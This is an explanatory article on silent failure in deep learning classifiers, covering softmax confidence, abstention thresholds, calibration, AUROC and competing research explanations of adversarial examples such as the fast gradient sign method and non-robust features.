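# Adversarial examples, unfamiliar inputs and silent failure in deep learning

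## What does it mean for a model to fail silently?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable parameters, on examples. Many of these networks are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph, an X-ray or a sentence and output one label from a fixed list. They can be very accurate on data that resemble their training examples, but they also give some wrong answers with high confidence scores. Some of these errors come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Others come from ordinary inputs that differ from the training data, such as a scan from a hospital that supplied no training images.

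Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, wrote that classifiers "often fail silently". Their example is a diagnostic model that should flag a hard case for a doctor but instead returns a confident diagnosis. Whether a wrong answer counts as a silent failure depends on the score the system computes for each answer and on the rule for raising an alarm when that score is low.

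### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The class with the highest probability becomes the answer, and that probability is the most common measure of confidence. If a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes produces logits of 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 84%. If the first logit were 6 instead of 4, the confidence would be 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many high-confidence errors to this exponential, because a small addition to a logit can greatly change the output.

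Softmax also discards information. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −1, −3 and −4 give the same 84%, although each is five lower than before. The probabilities must also sum to one over the classes in the training set, so a classifier shown a picture of a teapot still divides all the probability among cat, dog and fox, because no output stands for "none of these". Softmax confidence therefore measures relative fit among the known classes, and only testing can show how well it tracks the chance of being right.

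Other scores can be used in the same way. One is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over several classes. Another is the distance between the network's internal representation of an input and its representations of training examples.

### Thresholds and abstention

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the standard rule for using such a score. A classifier m answers input x, a function g assigns that answer a confidence, and the system returns the answer if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. A rejected answer can still be kept as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine, as in the scheme of *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying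 molecules.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 work with the optimal rule for abstaining, a confidence threshold determined by the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as referring the case to a person. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected loss is 10(1 − p), compared with 1 for the referral, so the system should abstain whenever p is below 0.9. This assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but softmax confidence may differ from that probability.

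A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it always reduces coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, and the reduction can be large. The same paper recounts a 2017 result in which Geifman and El-Yaniv lowered the error on the ImageNet photograph benchmark to 2% by letting the network answer only 60% of the images. Even then, they counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five.

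### The silent cell

Once a system has a threshold, every case falls into one of the table's four cells. The table follows the usage in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023).

| | Alarm raised (low confidence) | No alarm (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer wrong** | Caught failure (true positive) | **Silent failure** (false negative) |
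| **Answer right** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct answer accepted (true negative) |

"Positive" in this table means that the classifier failed, not that a patient has a disease. The convention varies, even between papers that share an author. Jaeger and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so a silent failure appears in their formulas as a false positive.

Whether a failure is silent depends on the classifier, the confidence score and the threshold together. Bungert and colleagues show an image from a clinical centre outside the training data that a model misclassified, and they compare two confidence scores for that prediction. The maximum softmax probability was low, so the error was flagged. The score from DeepGamblers, a method that learns when to abstain, was high, so the error went undetected. If a system runs several checks, a failure is silent only when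 the wrong answer passes all of them.

Engineers also use the term for whole systems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts an AI incident as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. By this definition, 19 of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources were silent. This share is not a general rate, because the collection could not include silent failures that nobody found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of software agents built on a language model, uses a wider criterion. It counts a failure as silent if an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. In such a case, a check may have worked while the delivery of its warning failed, and fixing that is different from fixing a model that gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

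### Where the wrong answers come from

Some errors are ordinary mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on familiar data, meaning inputs from the same distribution as the training set. They happen when the image lacks the evidence needed to identify its class, or when the network has fitted the data poorly.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, causes further errors. Jaeger and colleagues divide it by whether a known label is still correct. Under covariate shift, one of the known labels still fits an input that looks different, such as a blurred photograph or an animal of an unseen breed. Under new-class shift, no known label fits, so every answer is wrong and abstaining is the only good outcome. Researchers call an input from a different distribution out-of-distribution, or OOD. Such inputs do not always cause errors, since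 a classifier may label many blurred photographs correctly.

Bungert and colleagues classify shifts in medical imaging by cause. Corruption shift is damage to the image, acquisition shift comes from a new site, scanner or protocol, and manifestation shift comes from unseen variants of a disease. They traced one set of silent failures to skin images from a New York cancer centre whose data they had held out of training. Some malignant lesions in these images were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, so they resembled the benign lesions it contained.

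A model can fail silently even when its inputs don't change. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes feature shift, a change in the inputs, from label shift and concept shift. In label shift, similar inputs come to have different correct answers. For example, a cough that suggested a cold in 2018 suggested coronavirus in 2020. In concept shift, the meaning of a label varies over time or from place to place. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data would miss both label shift and concept shift.

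Jaeger and colleagues' list of failure sources does not include deliberate attacks. An attacker typically takes an input that the network classifies correctly and searches for a small change that makes the answer wrong. A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change under a stated measure. When errors come from shift, a labelled sample of the new data is enough to estimate how common they are. An attacker, however, can search specifically for errors that the detector also misses, so a good average catch rate on ordinary mistakes does not show that the detector will catch errors on attacked inputs.

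### Calibration and the single case

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that calibration, like accuracy, is defined only for a set of answers. A single answer is not enough to tell whether its 80% confidence was appropriate.

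A well-calibrated confidence score can also be useless. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. If it is right nine times in ten and outputs 90% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

A less artificial problem arises when the score does vary. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Calibration requires that 60% of the group have cancer, but the group could consist of two equal halves, one in which everybody has cancer and one in which 20% do. The score would then match the group's average but be off by 0.4 for each half. Better calibration cannot fix this, because the calibration error is already zero. The paper proposes a way to estimate a lower bound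 on the variation in risk among people with the same score, and cites earlier results showing that guarantees for individual cases are in general impossible.

Calibration does not rule out silent failures either. If a model gives 1,000 answers with a calibrated confidence of 95%, we should expect about 50 of them to be wrong, and a system that flags only answers below 90% confidence will flag none of those errors.

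### AUROC

Abstention requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, but the score need not be a probability. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how often this ordering holds. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have confidences of 0.55 and 0.90, and three right ones have 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99. The wrong answer has lower confidence in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

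A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still rank most correct answers above errors. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an average confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong. Its confidence on correct answers was usually higher still, so the AUROC for spotting errors was 0.93. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can spoil the ranking, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax values to exactly 1 and erases the order among them. For one accurate image classifier on CIFAR-10, this alone cut the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

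A higher AUROC does not necessarily mean that a user is safer from silent failure, because AUROC does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a training method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, provided the additional errors are easy to detect.

### Counting the alarms

In a hypothetical example, a classifier handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Its detector catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers by mistake. Then a shift raises the error rate to 20% and cuts the catch rate to 50%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

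| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors flagged | 160 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers flagged | 980 | 800 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 1,800 |
| **Silent failures** | **40** | **1,000** |
| Unflagged answers | 8,860 | 8,200 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 0.45% | 12% |

The error rate grew tenfold, and the number of silent failures grew twenty-five-fold. If the detector had kept catching 80% of errors, 400 would still have passed undetected, with no change in its AUROC. The other 600 passed because detection became weaker.

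*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, from generalized risk, the share of all cases that end as silent failures. After the shift, selective risk is 12% and generalized risk is 10%. Selective risk is the relevant figure for a person who has received an unflagged answer, and generalized risk suits someone judging the whole system.

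Reviewing only the flagged cases can be misleading. Before the shift, only 14% of flags mark a real error, so staff who review them mostly find nothing wrong. Afterwards, 56% of flags do. Someone who saw only these cases would notice the flags becoming more useful but miss that the unflagged answers had become far less reliable.

The starting rates in the example are close to what a simple score achieves on familiar data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images, and used softmax entropy to decide which answers to accept. The system accepted 84.82% of the images and was wrong on 2.05% of those, which is roughly 174 silent failures. It caught 75% of the errors and flagged about 11% of the correct answers. Gogulapati set the threshold using 1,000 labelled images, which guaranteed, at 95% confidence, a long-run error rate of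 at most 5% among accepted answers, provided that future images come from the same distribution as those 1,000. The example's drop to 50% is an assumption that this experiment does not support, because Gogulapati tested only one network, from a single training run, and no shifted images. If a shift of that size did occur, the 5% guarantee would no longer apply, and the threshold rule would not detect this.

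## Why can a tiny change to an input make a network confidently wrong?

A network that reads 98% of handwritten digits correctly can misread all of them after changes that leave the digits legible to a person. Researchers can reliably produce such changes and measure their effects, but they still disagree about the cause. The leading explanations suggest different remedies.

### The search for the smallest change

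Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and stated the attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

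Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within its allowed range, so the result is still a valid image.

Solving this exactly is hard, partly because f(x + r) = l is a yes-or-no condition with no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is low when the network gives label l a high probability. They then minimised

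c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r still in [0, 1]^m

using L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows gradients (slopes) towards a minimum. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts against reaching the label, and they searched over c for a small change that still produced l. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, the method would give the exact answer. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a smaller change than the one found may always exist.

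Szegedy and colleagues report that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a tiny change that made the network misclassify the image. For AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The altered pictures in the paper look unchanged, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". Another of the networks had about a billion parameters and had learned from YouTube images without labels. A car detector built on it stopped recognising cars when the images were altered in this way.

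On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, targeted changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a limit on how much AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. For each of its eight main layers, they derived an upper bound on the ratio of the change in the layer's output to the change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is the limit for the whole network. The network may never come near this limit, so it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small limit would rule them out.

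A silent failure usually takes more than the smallest change that alters the network's label. In principle, the smallest change leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, where their probabilities are almost equal, so a confidence threshold would flag many such errors. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) makes a similar point about security software. An attack that barely crosses the boundary fails as soon as someone adjusts the threshold, so the paper's attacker sets a maximum distance from the original input and lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible within it.

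Biggio and colleagues tested this on filters that detect malware in PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. With the filters set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, a linear filter missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack initially worked much less well on neural networks because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, which left it with no gradient to follow. Adding a term that drew each file towards known legitimate ones made the attack far more effective on the same networks.

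### The same change can fool several networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are accidents of one training run by checking whether a change that fools one network also fools others. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained networks A and B, which differ in size, on one half and network C, built like A, on the other. They altered the test digits to fool each network in turn and ran all three networks on each altered set. The table gives the share that each network got wrong.

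| Digits altered to fool | Size of change | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, change enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, change enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, change enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
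| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassify about 2% of unaltered digits. The smallest changes raise this only to between 5% and 8% when transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data. Enlarging the changes to a size of 0.1 without altering their direction raises the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. This suggests that the networks share the harmful directions, but that the decision boundary lies at a different distance along them in each network.

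Transfer also depends on the type of model. In a wider comparison of six MNIST models, each tested on digits altered to fool the others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The most resistant model classified digits from the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It still misclassified up to 34% of the altered digits.

Transfer matters because an attacker may not have access to the target network. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a substitute on only 100 PDF files, labelled by the target filter. Changes computed on the substitute fooled the real filter almost as often as changes computed with full knowledge of it.

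Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability. Such pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set, but one would lie near almost every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur. The idea is hard to reconcile with transfer, because separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

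### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score moves by w·η. Suppose that no single input may change by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest increase by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

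η = ε·sign(w), which gives w·η = ε·Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, grows with the number of inputs, while ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, then a change aligned with the signs of the weights moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, although each input value changes by the same amount in both cases.

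This also explains how the network can be confident in its error. If the score is the difference between two logits, the softmax formula gives the right class a probability of 95% when its logit is 2.95 higher. A shift of 5.9 towards the wrong class makes that class's logit 2.95 higher, so it gets the 95% instead.

For linear models the formula is exact. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways, because these are easier to train. They therefore replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input:

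η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the gradient shows which direction raises the loss, and the attack takes one step of size ε in that direction. It needs only one gradient computation, against the repeated optimisation of the 2013 attack. The table shows what it did to four models.

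| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout networks are built from piecewise linear units. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes to MNIST images are visible, but people can still read the digits.

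The last row matters most for silent failure. Each unit of an RBF (radial basis function) network responds only to inputs close to a stored point, so confidence falls as an input moves away. The attack still made the network misclassify more than half the inputs, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. A confidence threshold would have caught nearly all of the errors. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, every model that resisted the attack also fitted its training data badly.

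Their account also covers transfer, where an example made to fool one network fools others. If the direction of the change is what matters, adversarial examples should fill broad, continuous regions instead of tiny pockets. When the researchers varied the size of the change, ε, along the attack direction for one MNIST digit, the wrong answers formed long unbroken stretches. Networks trained on the same task would share these directions if they all resembled a linear model fitted to the same data. To test this, the researchers looked at attacked digits that both a maxout network and another model misread. The linear softmax model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the RBF network. Combining models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 87.9% of the digits wrong when the attack targeted only one member.

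If the linear argument is right, images with more pixels should also need smaller changes per pixel. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this with image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On one of them, the average squared change in a successful attack fell about fifteen-fold as resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper does not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the classifiers themselves.

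Taken strictly, though, the linear explanation is wrong about deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, which means they apply a separate linear function in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts exactly how many regions the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart passes through. If the network were linear around the image, the line would stay inside one region, but it crossed many, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

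*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time succeed more often than single-step attacks. This is further evidence of curvature, because recomputing the gradient of a truly linear function would change nothing. A weaker version of the linear explanation still holds. Thousands of small effects can add up as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction over the short distance of the attack, even if its exact value changes many times on the way.

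The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a geometric explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the decision boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. Test images rarely differ in those directions, so test accuracy stays high, but an attacker can deliberately move an image along them and across the boundary.

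### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including ones people can't perceive. An attack may work by changing the imperceptible patterns.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

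E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a faint pattern raises each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by an average of 0.002 in cat pictures and lowers each by the same amount in dog pictures, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each value. A single value is then very weak evidence of which animal is shown. Summed over the whole image, however, the pattern contributes about +301 for a cat and −301 for a dog, against noise with a standard deviation of about 39,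 so the total almost never has the wrong sign. An attacker can lower every value in a cat picture by one brightness step, 0.0039, which changes the average shift from +0.002 to −0.0019. The feature then indicates a dog about as strongly as it used to indicate a cat, though a person would not notice the change.

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

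If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them. When the target classes were random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. The visible content of the training images then consistently pointed to wrong answers, but the new network still reached 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

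*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the small alterations in the random version can also carry faint traces of robust features. These traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one such experiment. The fixed-target version avoids this problem because its robust features favour the wrong label.

Another objection, from Wallace (2019) in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to the normal test set. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the comparison but argued that it supports their view. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, a new model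 trained on that error learns that green suggests "frog", which is a real regularity in the data.

Shared features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images and measured each one's accuracy on normal test images. The more accurate designs were also fooled more often by attacks computed on the original network.

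Researchers still dispute how real these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted them from a supervised network (one trained on labelled images) and used them to train models in other ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, supervised training on images that contained only non-robust features kept 65% of its accuracy on normal images. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept only 14%. When the images contained only robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. The non-robust features do predict labels, but Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts that help with one kind of training.

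Ilyas and colleagues also made a "robust" dataset that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the classifier resisted only weak attacks. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, it kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained classifier. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, while a network trained directly against attacks kept 61.6%.

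### Weak spots of a single network

Some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack that changes an image to push one network towards a wrong label while keeping the right label for ten others trained on the same task. The attack succeeded against its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard one. Only 0.8% of the attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard method.

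Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. The new network gave the true label for only 2.5% of normal test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong names. The alterations exploited weaknesses of one network and carried no usable information about the classes.

A toy problem shows how such weak spots can arise from training alone. Nakkiran made images that were either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust when training stopped after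 one pass through the data. Fitting the mislabelled images during the longer training had moved the network's decision boundary close to all the other images.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to exclude such cases. They argued that fixing a model's flaws will not remove the whole problem as long as the model also relies on fragile but useful features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and showed the altered images to four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the average output of those four barely changed, they counted the example as a bug of the attacked network. If it changed about as much as it typically does between real images of the two classes, the attack had altered features that all the networks use. The table counts an example as a bug if the change was less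 than a tenth of that typical difference.

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks exploit bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none do at 8/255, a common budget in CIFAR-10 research. Crawford and colleagues stress that the two kinds lie on a continuum, so the shares depend on the cut-off. The shares also describe only one attack method, which follows the gradient and so tends to find shared features when the budget is large enough. Nakkiran's attack shows that someone who looks for bugs at 8/255 can find many.

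Standard adversarial examples are also more stable than those built not to transfer. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images, the standard examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while those built not to transfer went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases.

### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked which inputs a network accepts as a given class. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images x to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

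PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of input values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. To sample from this set, they started with an image of random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of class c, clipping pixel values to the legal range, until the probability passed 0.9.

They measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it equals

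(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The ratio equals k when the variance is equal along k directions and zero along the rest. It was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The maximum is 3,072. A second method, which compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

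The gap was even wider on larger images. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, gave a similar result, and the figure was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person. (The next section takes up why networks are confident about such inputs.)

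Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction must come close to almost any image, so that a short step from a dog picture is enough to reach the "cat" set. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions. From a random point x, the expected squared distance to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

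where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The point and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, and the difference between them has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

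With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. In the researchers' simulation, the full squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for those that extend in every direction. A real attack that changes every input value by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so even the nearest ellipsoids in the simulation are about four times as far away as such an attack can reach. The toy model supports the trend but doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

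The evidence from real networks is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, ranging from non-robust networks to the most robust available. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets. The squared distance from a random starting image to the set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the figure for natural images. In the few cases where the ratio was around 100, some of the samples began to look like the right animal. One of the most robust networks had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and its samples for these classes were recognisable.

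The correlations are harder to interpret because the samples start as random noise. This noise has equal variance in all directions, so the starting images already have a participation ratio of about 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep that high ratio. A network that needs large changes will give a lower one. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the images had to move, so the correlations with dimension and with distance are not independent evidence.

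"Dimension" here means the participation ratio, which measures how widely the samples spread. A network's output varies continuously, so any image with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 90%. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of these images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio doesn't give the set's volume, which the claim about exponentially many misclassified images depends on.

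The measurements also have practical limits. The nearest-neighbour estimates are only lower bounds, because they were still rising after a million samples. The sampling failed for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks whose gradients are hard to follow. The 90% confidence threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on natural images, while robust ones typically reach only 60% to 70% on those they classify correctly. For a robust network, the sampled set may therefore leave out most real pictures of the class, which alone could make the set look smaller.

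Finally, none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce this dimension. Robust training might lower it as a side effect while protecting the network in some other way. A much stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly and then measure accuracy under attack.

### Which explanations can be true together

Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks from the papers' titles, because the explanations are about different things. The linearity explanation is about how a large number of tiny changes add up to a large one. The work on non-robust features is about why training gives weight to the directions that an attacker uses. Both explanations apply to the same pattern in the made-up cat and dog example. The pattern adds up over many pixels, which makes it useful and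 also lets an attacker reverse it.

The geometric account is also consistent with the linear explanation. A two-class linear model has more than 90% confidence wherever its score exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it has as many dimensions as the input space. Since even the simplest linear classifier produces a high-dimensional set, finding one in a deep network doesn't count against the linear explanation. Salvatore and colleagues do see a conflict with the feature account. They argue that if fragile features were the only cause, robust networks would merely ignore those features, and the whole set would not shrink as it does. This argument isn't decisive, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns might well accept fewer noise-like images.

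Other claims exclude each other. Isolated pockets can't explain the long unbroken stretches of wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues found. A network also can't be strictly linear around an input, because the path of an attack crosses many linear regions. Nakkiran's results rule out the claim that every adversarial example relies on features shared between networks.

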